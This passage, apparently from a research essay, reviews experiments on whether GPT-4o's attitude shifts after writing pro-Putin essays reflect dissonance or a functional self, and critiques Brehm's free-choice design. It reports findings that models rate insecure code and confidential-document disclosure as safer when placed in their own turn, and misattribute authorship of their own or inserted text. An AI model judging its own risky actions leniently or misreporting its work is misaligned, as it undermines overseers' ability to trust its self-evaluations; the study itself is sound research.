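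A person remembers writing an essay, but GPT-4o has no separate record of having written one. If a researcher saves one of its essays and later pastes it word for word into the same turn after the same prompt, the model will compute the same probabilities for its next word as it did after writing the essay, apart from tiny numerical differences. Authorship can therefore affect the ratings only through traces in the context window, such as the turn the essay is in, any statement about who wrote it, and how closely it resembles what the model would have written.

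Cummins and colleagues are right that the act of writing leaves nothing behind except text. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 examine whether that text affects a model's behaviour.

### More certainty after its own words

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next token when they process text from different sources. Their measure is entropy,

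H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If the model is sure of the next token, H is zero, and if it considers k tokens equally likely, H is log k.

G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models. They presented each answer in three formats: in the model's turn, in the user's turn and without any chat markers. In all three, Llama was more certain after its own answers than after the other models', and it was most certain when its own answers were in its own turn. Llama's answers might simply have been easier to predict, so they repeated the comparison with every pairing of five models. Each model was most certain when processing its own answers.

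The effect seems to come from the later stages of training, which turn a general text predictor into an assistant. The version of Llama without that training was about equally certain whichever model had written the text, and the format made only a modest difference. The effect also grew with model size, from essentially absent at about two billion parameters to lowering entropy by 0.1 to 0.4 units at about 70 billion. This is equivalent to choosing among roughly 10% to 33% fewer equally likely words.

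These results contradict the claim that a model processes all text alike whoever wrote it, but they don't show that a model finds its own text more persuasive. Part of the explanation is that a model's own words are mostly words it considered likely, and G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising words make a model more certain about what follows. They traced part of the effect to an internal signal of surprise. In an essay experiment, that certainty might raise d for self-written essays just by making the ratings more uniform.

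### Disowning inserted words

Models can sometimes report that someone else put words in their turn. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

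Lindsey then tested what this answer depends on. While the model was processing the sentence before the forced reply, he added the pattern of internal activity that represents bread. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. As a control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the bread pattern after the reply did not have a similar effect. The answer therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model was already representing the word before it appeared.

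A model can disown a random word much more easily than an essay praising Putin. When the prompt asks for such an essay, the model would be about to write one, so an essay supplied to it might fit its internal state quite well.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used longer and more natural insertions. They asked models to choose between options such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text, it correctly said yes in 9% to 35% of these cases, depending on where the text was. It never said this about text it had written itself. With more explicit prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

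The model's behaviour often changed without the model saying that text had been inserted. In one version, Wang and colleagues fabricated a complete earlier answer and had the user ask for a final choice. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still said that the inserted answer was its own. In another 4%, it identified the insertion but went along with the inserted answer anyway. Asking a model who wrote an essay is therefore a poor way to find out whether authorship affects its ratings.

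A model's return to its usual preference is also not clear evidence that it recognised that it hadn't written the text. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models identified inserted text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they reverted. A model might revert in the same way after writing a contrary essay itself. GPT-4o, though, had no strong prior view of Putin to return to.

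### Judging text in its own turn

The experiments closest to the dispute test whether models evaluate the same material differently when it appears to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-4o, rate computer code for correctness or security risk, and rate actions, such as forwarding a confidential document, for risk. The material appeared either in the model's earlier turn or in a user's message in a new conversation, and either the same model or another source had produced it.

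Models tended to rate material more favorably when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code there. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had disclosed the document. The true source also mattered in the code tests, where the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the code and often disappeared when another model had.

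Khullar and colleagues also had models rate the harmfulness of essays on ethical dilemmas. The models had not written these essays, but placing an essay in a model's own turn lowered its harm rating more often than it raised it. This is the nearest parallel to placing a Putin essay in GPT-4o's turn, but the models rated the essays and not their subjects, and a model could rate an essay on Putin more favorably without changing its rating of Putin.

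Telling a model that it had written some insecure code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise, and then rate their own and one another's selections. Ratings averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when the label was "your own selection" and 4.5 when it was "another language model". All ten models gave higher ratings with the "your own selection" label, and the labels had this effect whether they were true or false.

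The two results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.4 points is about 7% of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call their effect weak because moving the code into the model's own turn had a much larger effect. Taste may also be easier to influence than a judgement about whether code is secure.

Chae and colleagues found that a selection's true source had no effect in the labelled experiment, partly because they had paired selections that each model rated about equally without labels. Their unlabelled experiment is a better test. After they adjusted for the quality of the selections and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same ratings, models did not score their own selections higher overall (a difference of 0.003 points). A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against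 10% by chance, so the selections did carry signs of their source, but the models evidently didn't use them to favour themselves.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to its first answer if it could see that answer when answering again. This tendency disappeared when the researchers said that the answer came from a different model of similar size. The model then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it could not, which is not a significant difference. This resembles commitment to one's own decisions, although the model may simply have given less weight to an answer from an unknown source.

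What a model treats as its own can depend on the name in its instructions. In later work by Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, models paired positive words with their own names and negative words with competitors' names. APS's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* reports that when the researchers told a model it was a different one, it favoured that model instead.

Together, these experiments suggest that models can distinguish their own text from supplied text, though not reliably. How well they do this varies with the model, the task and the kind of cue. None of the experiments measured whether a model's opinion of a politician changes more after it writes an essay than after a user supplies the same essay.

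### Crossing authorship with choice

Study 2 varied choice but not authorship, and Cummins and colleagues varied authorship but not choice. A better experiment would vary both and use identical essays throughout. Researchers could first have a model write 150 essays for Putin and 150 against him, leaving out any that mention being written on request. They would then use every essay in all four of these conditions:

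| | Choice of side | Assigned side |
|---|---|---|
| Essay in the model's turn | "You are free to write either type." | "We have assigned you this type." |
| Essay in the user's message | "The writer was free to write either type." | "We had assigned the writer this type." |

The rest of the prompt would stay the same as far as possible, including the tone and the explanation that the researchers need more essays of one type. The user would present the supplied essays as a third person's work, so that the model is less likely to take them as the user's opinion.

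The researchers would calculate the choice effect separately for each row, as in Study 2. If favourable text only leads to favourable ratings, both effects should be close to zero. If words such as "free" strengthen the influence of any essay, both should be positive and about equal. If the model responds to having chosen its own act, the effect should be clearly larger in the top row.

A positive effect in the bottom row would not be strange, because a reader may reasonably take an essay more seriously if its writer was free to argue the other side. The test is therefore the difference in the choice effect between the two rows, rather than its presence in the top row. Researchers could also add a group in which they offer the model a choice of which side to read and then supply the essay. If that choice increased the shift as much as a choice of what to write, then making a choice would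 matter but writing the essay would not.

The studies of inserted text suggest some precautions. The researchers should also place essays by another model in the tested model's turn, since Khullar and colleagues found that position and true source both matter. Half the model's own essays should come from the choice prompt and half from the assignment prompt, because G. and Lindsey found that even a model's own text makes it less certain when it doesn't fit what the model was about to say. The researchers should also inspect the exact text that reaches the model. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a clue to who had written the messages.

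To check whether the model treats the inserted essays as its own, researchers could ask it who wrote them, using a separate copy of each conversation so that the question can't affect the ratings. The answers would need careful interpretation, because Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful programming work when Wang and colleagues asked about it.

The experiment would need 1,200 conversations, 150 for each side in each of the four conditions. Study 2 used groups of the same size and measured a choice effect of 0.563 with a standard error of 0.090. The difference between two such effects would have a standard error of about 0.127. If the choice effect were 0.563 for the model's own essays and zero for supplied ones, the difference would be more than four standard errors and easy to detect. If supplied essays produced half the choice effect, the difference would be only 2.2 standard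 errors, and reaching three would require about 275 conversations per group.

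## Whether the shift is dissonance, and whether it implies a self

Even if the crossed experiment showed that a nominal choice strengthened the effect of a model's own essays and not of supplied ones, the result would only describe when the ratings move. Calling the shift dissonance is a claim about why they move. Lehr and colleagues described GPT-4o's behaviour as "cognitive consistency" in the title of their January 2025 preprint, but as "cognitive dissonance" in the title of the article published later that year. Dissonance in Festinger's theory is a kind of discomfort, and a system could favour consistent answers without any discomfort. Lehr and colleagues write in the preprint that attitude change in people usually goes with states such as arousal and discomfort "that an LLM cannot experience".

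### Discomfort and the pill experiment

In 1977, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper tested for discomfort by giving people something else to blame for it, a method Zanna and Cooper had already used in *Dissonance and the pill* (1974). In the 1974 study, they gave students a pill with no active ingredient and said they were studying how a drug affects memory. They told some students that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects. While the students waited for the pill to take effect, the experimenters had them write an essay supporting a ban on inflammatory speakers at universities, which the students opposed. They gave only some students a nominal choice about writing it.

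Among students who expected no side effects, those with a choice ended up more favourable to the ban than those without one. This difference disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense and grew among those who expected it to relax them.

Zanna and Cooper argue that writing the essay made the students tense, and that whether they changed their opinion depended on what they blamed for the tension. Students who expected the pill to make them tense could blame the pill and keep their opinion. Students who expected it to calm them could not blame it, and their tension would have seemed especially strong. This result is hard to explain with Bem's theory, which involves no tension.

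Cooper, Zanna and Taves (1978) then changed the arousal itself. They told people that their pill was a placebo, but gave some an amphetamine and others a sedative. Attitudes shifted more with the amphetamine and less with the sedative. In Elliot and Devine (1994), people reported more discomfort after agreeing to argue against their own view, and less once they had stated a new attitude.

The pill experiment had only about ten people per group. It also depended on a choice effect that the replication by Vaidis and colleagues did not find in thousands of students. Students in the replication did feel uncomfortable when they argued for higher fees, but those who felt worse did not change their attitudes more. There is therefore stronger evidence that writing against one's own view is uncomfortable than that the discomfort changes people's minds.

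### A counterpart to discomfort in a model

A model's reports of discomfort would be weak evidence, because its training text contains many descriptions of how people feel. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova describes this as the gaming problem, in which a model can use patterns in its training data to report an experience without having it.

Researchers could instead look for a state that does the same job as discomfort. In an open model, they would first need to find a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model writes against a position it has consistently expressed and weak when it writes in favour of it. The pattern should appear before the model gives its rating and fade afterwards if the rating fits the essay. Above all, suppressing the pattern should reduce the shift even though the essay is still in the context window.

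Suppressing or adding internal activity would resemble the experiment with real drugs. A version of the inert-pill experiment would be easier to run but harder to interpret. Researchers could tell the model that a software fault might make its answers seem strained, then see whether the rating still shifted. But the model might discount the whole conversation because of the warning, or reproduce a published result about misattributed tension. Changing the internal activity directly adds no warning to the context window for the model to react to.

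Neither Lehr and colleagues' original studies nor Cummins and colleagues' repetitions included internal measurements, which outsiders can't make on GPT-4o. A study of open models includes some related measurements, but it uses the word "dissonance" differently.

### Two other uses of the word

Qi and Lerman use "cognitive dissonance" to mean a model's encounter with evidence that conflicts with its answer. In their experiment on health claims, a model could resolve the conflict by moving towards the evidence, moving away from it or keeping its answer. They found no consistent movement away. Every model was more persuadable on other claims than on clearly false ones. The average increase in trust elasticity was largest for Llama (0.261) and smallest for GPT-4o (0.119).

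For Llama and Qwen, whose weights are public, they also measured the model's internal uncertainty, H. This is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the seven possible answers, divided by log 7 so that it runs from 0 (all the probability on one answer) to 1 (all seven equally likely). They recorded how much H changed when the models were shown the contrary evidence. They also compared the model's stated confidence, C, with its internal certainty, 1 − H. A model that states a confidence of 0.9 when H is 0.4 is overconfident by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

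In Llama, larger changes in uncertainty correlated with larger changes of stance (r = 0.19). In Qwen, that correlation was weaker and not significant (r = 0.12), but overconfidence correlated with larger changes of stance (r = 0.18). Correlations of 0.18 and 0.19 account for only 3% to 4% of the variation. Uncertainty is also a poor measure of discomfort, since a model can be unsure without having contradicted itself. Qi and Lerman say that showing a causal link would require intervening on the model's internal representations.

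Kundu and Goswami use the word "dissonance" for reactions to contradictory prompts. They had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios designed to provoke dissonance, and GPT-4o mini produce 200 variations on them. Three models answered, and another model scored the answers for contradiction, internal consistency, complexity of rationalisation and sensitivity to context.

| Model | Contradiction (0 to 4) | Rationalisation (0 to 3) | Low dissonance | Moderate | High |
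|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.735 | 2.405 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.455 | 2.21 | 59.5% | 39% | 1.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.865 | 2.245 | 79.5% | 20% | 0.5% |

The overall labels are hard to interpret. Higher scores for internal consistency are supposed to mean more coherent answers, yet all three models scored below 0.25 out of 2. Either the answers were almost completely incoherent, which doesn't fit the low contradiction scores, or the scoring model reversed the scale. The experiment also didn't measure attitudes before and after an act, so it can't show that a model changed an attitude to fit what it had done.

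Both studies concern how models handle inconsistency, but neither has a model write an essay and then rate the essay's subject, so their "dissonance" scores provide little evidence about the Putin essays. In a third usage, which Qi and Lerman trace to Liu and colleagues (2023), "dissonance" means a mismatch between what a model outputs and what its internal activity suggests is true. That mismatch also provides little evidence about the Putin essays.

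### Five explanations of the Putin results

The simplest explanation for the shift is that favourable text in the context makes a model more likely to produce favourable text. This accounts for the shift after essays the model was given and for the large shift after essays it was ordered to write. The effect should be strongest when nothing else determines the answer, and GPT-4o's ratings of Putin's leadership started near the middle of the scale.

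In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, by giving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B a number before asking it to estimate a quantity. The number typically had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but when the quantity was invented, the model came close to repeating the number. Bose points out that this may be sensible, since the prompt contained no other information.

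Another test is to vary the essay's length. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, models' answers on some political topics kept shifting as they read more text, although their answers on progressive topics shifted early or not at all. If tone accumulates, a 1,200-word essay might move the rating of Putin further than a 600-word one. But carry-over of tone alone can't explain why a nominal choice increased the shift.

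**Deference to the requester.** GPT-4o may have adjusted its ratings to agree with a user who seemed to like Putin, even though it was instructed to give its "true perceptions". A user who insists on praise seems to want it more than one who offers a choice, so if GPT-4o were simply deferring, its ratings should shift more after an order. In Study 2, they shifted more when it was given a choice.

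Deference could still explain the results if the model obeys the instruction to disregard the essay more fully when it was ordered to write it. Researchers could test for deference by having the user say, "I think Putin is a terrible leader, but I need an essay in his favour." If the model is trying to agree with the user, its rating of Putin should fall.

The model may treat an essay as better evidence of its writer's views when the writer chose to write it than when the writer was ordered to, and continue the conversation accordingly. This explanation applies Bem's self-perception theory to a transcript. It predicts a larger attitude shift under free choice without assuming any tension in the model.

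Self-perception also suits a model with no strong prior view. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which discusses why people come to behave like their avatars in virtual worlds, says that self-perception fits cases where a person's inner state is vague, while dissonance fits cases where belief and action clearly contradict each other. GPT-4o's rating of Putin's overall leadership looks more like the vague case.

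The shift could be an imitation of human patterns. A model trained on human writing could learn that people who volunteer an argument tend to stand by it, or it could have learned about dissonance experiments from textbooks and be reproducing their results. Lehr and colleagues think the effects most likely reflect "emergent mimicry" of human characteristics, which is imitation in a broad sense. Recall of published experiments would weaken their interpretation more, because the model might then show the pattern only in tasks that resemble a known study.

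Bose's main experiment shows how to test for this. It presents each classic study in two ways, naming the study in the prompt or describing the task as routine, and it uses both the textbook material and new material with the same structure. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B when the prompt gave it no personality:

| Effect | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | New material, unnamed | New material, named |
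|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: agreeing with a group's obvious error | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing: preferring the safe option more when the prompt describes gains than when it describes losses | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Sunk cost: continuing a failing project because of money already spent | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes gave the correct answer and then said it would follow the group anyway, so it evidently had not misjudged the task. But the name of an experiment may act as a hint about what to do, and Bose proposes testing this by mislabelling a task. Naming the conformity study made almost no difference to two Llama models unless the prompt also described them as agreeable. With that description, the larger Llama conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook task but only 3.8% on the new one, as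 one would expect if it were recalling the original study.

Bose did not run an induced compliance experiment. Lehr and colleagues never named dissonance in their prompts, so a name can't have caused their result. But they told GPT-4o that the essays were for a study, and they based the choice wording on human dissonance experiments. These cues could have been enough for GPT-4o to recognise the procedure. Bose did not test whether such cues have an effect without a name in the prompt.

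Textbooks have long taught that choice increases attitude change. GPT-4o's ratings followed that pattern, but those of the students in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues did not. This is weak, indirect evidence that GPT-4o was recalling published findings rather than reflecting what it had absorbed about how people actually behave. But the same textbooks say that people change little when they have no choice, and GPT-4o's ratings changed a lot in that condition, so recall can't be the whole explanation.

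One explanation is that the model has a functional drive for consistency, which pushes its later answers to fit its earlier commitments and pushes harder when the conflict is greater. The best support comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, which asked Google's Gemma 3 which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again with its first answer either hidden or visible. Overall, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. GPT-4o also showed this bias. The paper describes it as a "drive to maintain consistency with prior commitments".

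That result resembles commitment, but the model was sticking to its own best guess. In induced compliance, the essay is supposed to conflict with the model's view, and the experiment tests whether that view then changes. The same study found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so any drive to stay committed is easy to overcome.

The sunk-cost result is weak evidence against a general drive to reduce dissonance. People often keep funding a failing project partly to justify their earlier decision, but gpt-oss-120B never continued for that reason. However, in Bose's scenarios, abandoning the project was explicitly described as more cost-effective, and the model was told about the earlier investment rather than making it.

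### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations on six tests. "Smaller" and "larger" refer to the shift towards the essay. In the row on supplied essays, they are relative to the shift with the model's own essays. The last column covers the pilots and two main studies by Lehr and colleagues, and the three repetitions by Cummins and colleagues.

| Test | Carry-over of tone | Deference to requester | Inference from conduct | Imitation of published findings | Drive for consistency | Tested? |
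|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies the essay | Same | Depends on whether the user seems to agree with it | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Partly: ratings shifted, but with no test of relative size |
| Nominal choice instead of an order | No difference | Smaller | Larger | Larger | Larger | Yes: larger |
| Large reward instead of a small one | No difference | Larger | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | No |
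| Chance to affirm other values | No difference | No difference | No difference | Smaller | Smaller, on Steele's theory | No |
| Fresh conversation | No shift | No shift | No shift | No shift | No shift | No |
| Fresh conversation with a note about the essay | Little or no shift | Little or no shift | Shift | Shift | Shift | No |

To test the effect of reward, the prompt could offer a tip of either one dollar or 200 dollars. GPT-4o can't spend the money, but a large tip would still give a reader of the conversation a reason for the essay other than the writer's opinion. If the model infers its attitude from its behavior, the larger tip should therefore produce a smaller shift. A deferential model might shift more, because a large tip suggests that the user badly wants Putin praised.

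To test affirmation, researchers could have the model write about a value it consistently expresses, such as honesty, between the essay and the rating. In a comparison condition, the model would write the same amount about something neutral, since any additional text might dilute the essay's influence. If only the passage about honesty reduced the shift, neither carry-over nor Bem's theory would explain the reduction.

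Testing the model in a fresh conversation doesn't separate the explanations, because with memory off and the weights unchanged, the essay can't affect the next chat under any of them. A more useful test would add a note to the new chat, such as "In an earlier chat, you freely chose to write an essay arguing that Putin is a good leader," without including the essay. The note contains hardly any praise to carry over, so a large shift would suggest that the model was responding to information about its own conduct. Researchers could also test a second version of the note, in which the user had ordered the essay.

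The main obstacle to showing that a model has a consistency drive is that imitation would produce almost the same results. A model could have learned to reproduce any published dissonance result, so more replications of classic experiments won't distinguish the two explanations.

To test whether the model is recalling the expected result, researchers could falsely tell it that the study concerns a well-known effect in which people turn against whatever they have just argued for. If its ratings then moved away from the essay's position, it would be following the description. If they still moved towards that position, recall would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also look inside an open model for the state described earlier and suppress it. Imitation could also depend on an internal state, so it would be more informative to find that one state grows with the degree of conflict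 across unfamiliar tasks and controls the shift in all of them.

### The argument for a functional self

Lehr and colleagues draw a further conclusion from the choice effect. Their argument has three steps:

1. GPT-4o's ratings shifted more after a nominal choice than after an order.
2. An agent's choice can affect consistency in this way only if the agent exists, "at least as a point of cognitive reference".
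3. GPT-4o has therefore developed some functional analogue of the human sense of self.

"Kernels of Selfhood" concludes that GPT-4o has the "kernels" of a humanlike drive towards consistency. It adds that the results do not suggest that the model is conscious, has free will or experiences dissonance as people do, because a system can behave like a person without sharing these traits.

The evidence is fairly strong that GPT-4o responded differently to the two prompts, but weaker that it was responding to having a choice, because the prompts also differed in tone and in the reasons they included.

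Lehr and colleagues defend the second step by pointing out that the major theories of consistency, including Aronson's, Steele's and Bem's, all refer to a self. But those theories are about people, who already have selves, so they don't show that a system whose answers depend on choice must have one.

Bem's own work contains a counterexample. In 1967, he described Festinger and Carlsmith's procedure to people who had not taken part and asked them to estimate a participant's attitude. Their estimates followed the pattern of the original results, varying with the outside pressure on the participant, even though the act was somebody else's. They had to think of the participant as an agent, but the estimates did not need to involve their own selves. GPT-4o could likewise produce a choice effect by estimating what the writer of the essay thinks.

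Lehr and colleagues also cite reports of consistency effects in monkeys and rats. If those reports are right, either rats have the relevant kind of self or some consistency effects need very little of one. The animals did not write essays they had nominally chosen to write, so the comparison is relevant only to the broader claim that consistency depends on having a self.

The third step depends on how much "functional analogue" means. Zakharova argues that language models lack a persisting subject, since each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre. A character who speaks in the first person throughout doesn't supply one, just as a fictional diary can read as deeply introspective although the diarist never existed.

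Zakharova's next argument is about mistaken identity. Someone who feels pain may be wrong about its cause, but can't be wrong about whose pain it is. Zakharova argues that a model's judgements about itself rest on public text that could equally support a judgement about another system. This fits GPT-4o's case, because all its evidence when it rates Putin after writing an essay is in a transcript that another model could also read.

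These arguments are about introspection, but Lehr and colleagues make a weaker claim. The point about public evidence also doesn't rule out a functional self. On Bem's theory, people learn about their own attitudes from evidence an onlooker could use, and nobody concludes that they have no selves. Zakharova's third argument is more relevant. Many systems monitor and regulate their own states without introspecting, so a functional test needs a criterion that separates a self from ordinary self-regulation, and Lehr and colleagues don't give one.

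They have a good reply. Neither carry-over of tone nor simple deference predicts the choice effect. Inference from conduct does predict it, but only if the model connects the writer of the essay with the speaker who is about to give the rating. Bem asked onlookers what somebody else thought, whereas Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its own "true perceptions". If GPT-4o answered by working out what a writer who chose freely would think, it treated that writer as itself when answering. That may be all that is needed for a self that serves only as a point of reference.

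This reply is persuasive if the choice effect is larger for the model's own essays than for supplied ones, which the crossed experiment would test. If the effect is equally large for both, GPT-4o is probably just giving more weight to essays that someone wrote freely, which does not require a self. A larger effect for its own essays would still support only a very limited self, one that is built from the conversation and ends with it. It would not establish the humanlike drive that Lehr and colleagues also infer, because a model can keep track of which words are its own without being driven to agree with them.

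## The free-choice experiment and the error it can produce

If a model has a drive to stay consistent with itself, it should also show that drive after an ordinary choice between two things it rates about equally. Dissonance theory predicts the same for people. Someone who picks one of two similar items can ease the discomfort of giving up what was good about the other by coming to like the chosen item more and the rejected one less. Brehm designed the free-choice experiment to look for this change. The design has a statistical flaw that psychologists mostly overlooked for half a century, and an experiment on a language model can easily repeat it.

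### Rate, choose and rate again

Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* reports an experiment with 225 women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota. The experimenter told each student that she was helping several manufacturers with consumer research. She rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 (not at all desirable) to 8 (extremely desirable). The experimenter then told her she would receive one of the products as payment and could choose between two, supposedly picked at random.

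In fact, the experimenter had used her ratings to pick the pair. One product was always fairly desirable, rated about 5, 6 or 7. The other was rated lower, by an average of about one point for some students and by two or three points for others. After the student chose, the experimenter boxed the chosen product, tied the box with string and put it with the student's belongings. Later, with the products out of sight, the student rated all eight again.

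The spreading of alternatives is

spread = (C₂ − C₁) − (R₂ − R₁),

where C₁ and C₂ are the chosen item's ratings before and after the choice, and R₁ and R₂ are the rejected item's.

After a choice between closely rated products, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.20 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, a spread of 0.86. After an easier choice, between products that had started two or three points apart, the spread was 0.47. Other students read short reports on the two products before rating them again, and their spreads were 0.60 after a close choice and −0.37 after an easier one. Brehm adjusted for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be less extreme the second time. All four adjusted spreads were positive, and they were still larger after close choices.

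Another 30 students received a product without choosing it. Their adjusted rating of it did not change, so ownership alone could not explain why ratings of chosen products rose. Brehm also left out 48 students who had chosen the product they rated lower. Their choices hint at the flaw, because unless they had changed their minds within minutes or chosen carelessly, their first ratings had not captured what they really preferred.

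### Spread without any change of attitude

Suppose a person first rates two items, A and B, at 5 each. The ratings are imprecise. Each item's true value to this person is either 4 or 6, with equal chance and independently of the other. The person picks the item that is truly better, or tosses a coin if they are equal, and then rates both accurately. There are four equally likely cases:

| True value of A | True value of B | Chosen item | Spread |
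|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Either | (6 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 0 |
| 6 | 4 | A | (6 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 2 |
| 4 | 6 | B | (6 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 2 |
| 4 | 4 | Either | (4 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 0 |

The expected spread is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1, even though the person's attitude to both items stayed the same. The person chose the item they already preferred, so labelling the items "chosen" and "rejected" sorted them by true value. The second ratings then showed a difference that did not appear in the first.

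Chen and Risen made this argument in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). They offered a proof that spread will appear without any attitude change if ratings reflect preferences imperfectly and choices at least partly follow preferences. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed that the theorem is false in general by building a model that meets its assumptions but can produce a negative spread. They also proved that the theorem holds when the two first ratings are identical, as in the example above. They still regard Brehm's design as flawed, because a sound test should show no spread in people whose preferences never change.

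The error also produces the pattern Brehm predicted from dissonance theory, in which ratings spread further apart after hard choices than after easy ones. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants with fixed preferences and noisy ratings, and found a clear spread after hard choices and almost none after easy ones. When one item starts far ahead, the choice adds little information about preferences beyond what the ratings already showed.

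Brehm's precautions don't remove the problem. He adjusted for regression using only the first rating, not the information from the choice. He also dropped students who chose a lower-rated product from the groups that chose, but the gift group still included students who would have made that choice. When Chen and Risen made the same uneven comparison in their own data, they got a significant result (p = .046), although a fair comparison in that experiment found no effect of choosing.

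A related error can affect experiments that measure a later choice instead of a rating. Suppose a child rates three fruits equally, picks the apple over the banana, and then chooses between the banana and a cherry. If the child has a strict order of preference despite the equal ratings, three orders are consistent with the first choice: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The banana beats the cherry in only one of them, so the child should choose it about a third of the time. In an experiment of this kind with stickers, four-year-olds chose the one they had already rejected 37% of the time. The researchers had compared this rate with 50% and concluded that rejecting a sticker made the children like it less.

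Essay experiments mostly avoid this error because nearly everyone agrees to write. Experiments that gave GPT-4o a nominal choice of essay mostly avoid it too, because the model seems always to have written the one the researchers asked for.

### What remains of the human effect

One remedy is to add a group that rates everything twice and chooses only afterwards. Their choice can't have affected either rating, but it reveals their preferences just as well. In the worked example, this group would also have an expected spread of 1. The effect of choosing is the spread among people who chose after the first rating and before the second, minus the spread in this added group.

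Chen and Risen tried this with students who ranked 15 art prints and chose between their seventh and ninth. In the first experiment, 80 students made 12 choices each and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked. The spread was 2.20 places when the choice came between the two rankings and 1.75 when it came after both, which is not a significant difference. In the second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose, and the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 (p = .06). So between about half and four fifths of the apparent effect was present before students made the choice.

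The other remedy is a blind choice, which can't reflect preferences. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment in which people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, but not to those a computer had picked. In the worked example, someone choosing blind would pick the better item half the time, so spreads of 2 and −2 would cancel out.

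Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that used these remedies and found an effect of d = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the uncorrected design. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies and found d = 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that selective publication explained the effect.

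People therefore probably come to prefer what they have chosen, though less than Brehm's design suggests. This effect now has better support than the choice effect in essay experiments. But the 43 studies averaged only about 50 participants each, and the choice effect on essays also seemed well supported until Vaidis and colleagues tested it on thousands of students. The result also doesn't favour dissonance over self-perception, since both predict higher ratings for a chosen item.

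### Running the design on a model

Random variation between conversations can create the same error in a model. Suppose a model's average ratings for two items are 5.4 and 4.6, but it happens to rate both 5 the first time. It will probably choose the item it usually rates higher, and its next ratings will probably favour that item too. If it always chose that item, the expected spread would be 0.8 points even if the choice had no effect on the ratings.

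Researchers can measure this noise by asking for the same rating again in new conversations. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.45 points, as GPT-4o's ratings of Putin's leadership roughly did, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.45 / √100 = 0.045 points. If two items have nearly equal averages, the model's choice between them then reveals much less about which one it already preferred.

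A model may judge a pair differently from two items it rates separately, so matching is not quite enough. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that models have strong, reproducible preferences among equally valid answers, but that the wording of the question can change which features influence their choices. Researchers therefore also need one version of the conversation without the choice and another with a choice unrelated to the model's preferences.

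One sound procedure would be:

1. Write short descriptions of about 40 things with no right answer, such as invented holiday destinations.
2. Have the model rate each one 100 times from 1 to 7, in new conversations and several wordings. Pair destinations whose averages differ by less than 0.1 points.
3. In a new conversation, describe both destinations in a pair and ask the model to choose one. List each destination first equally often.
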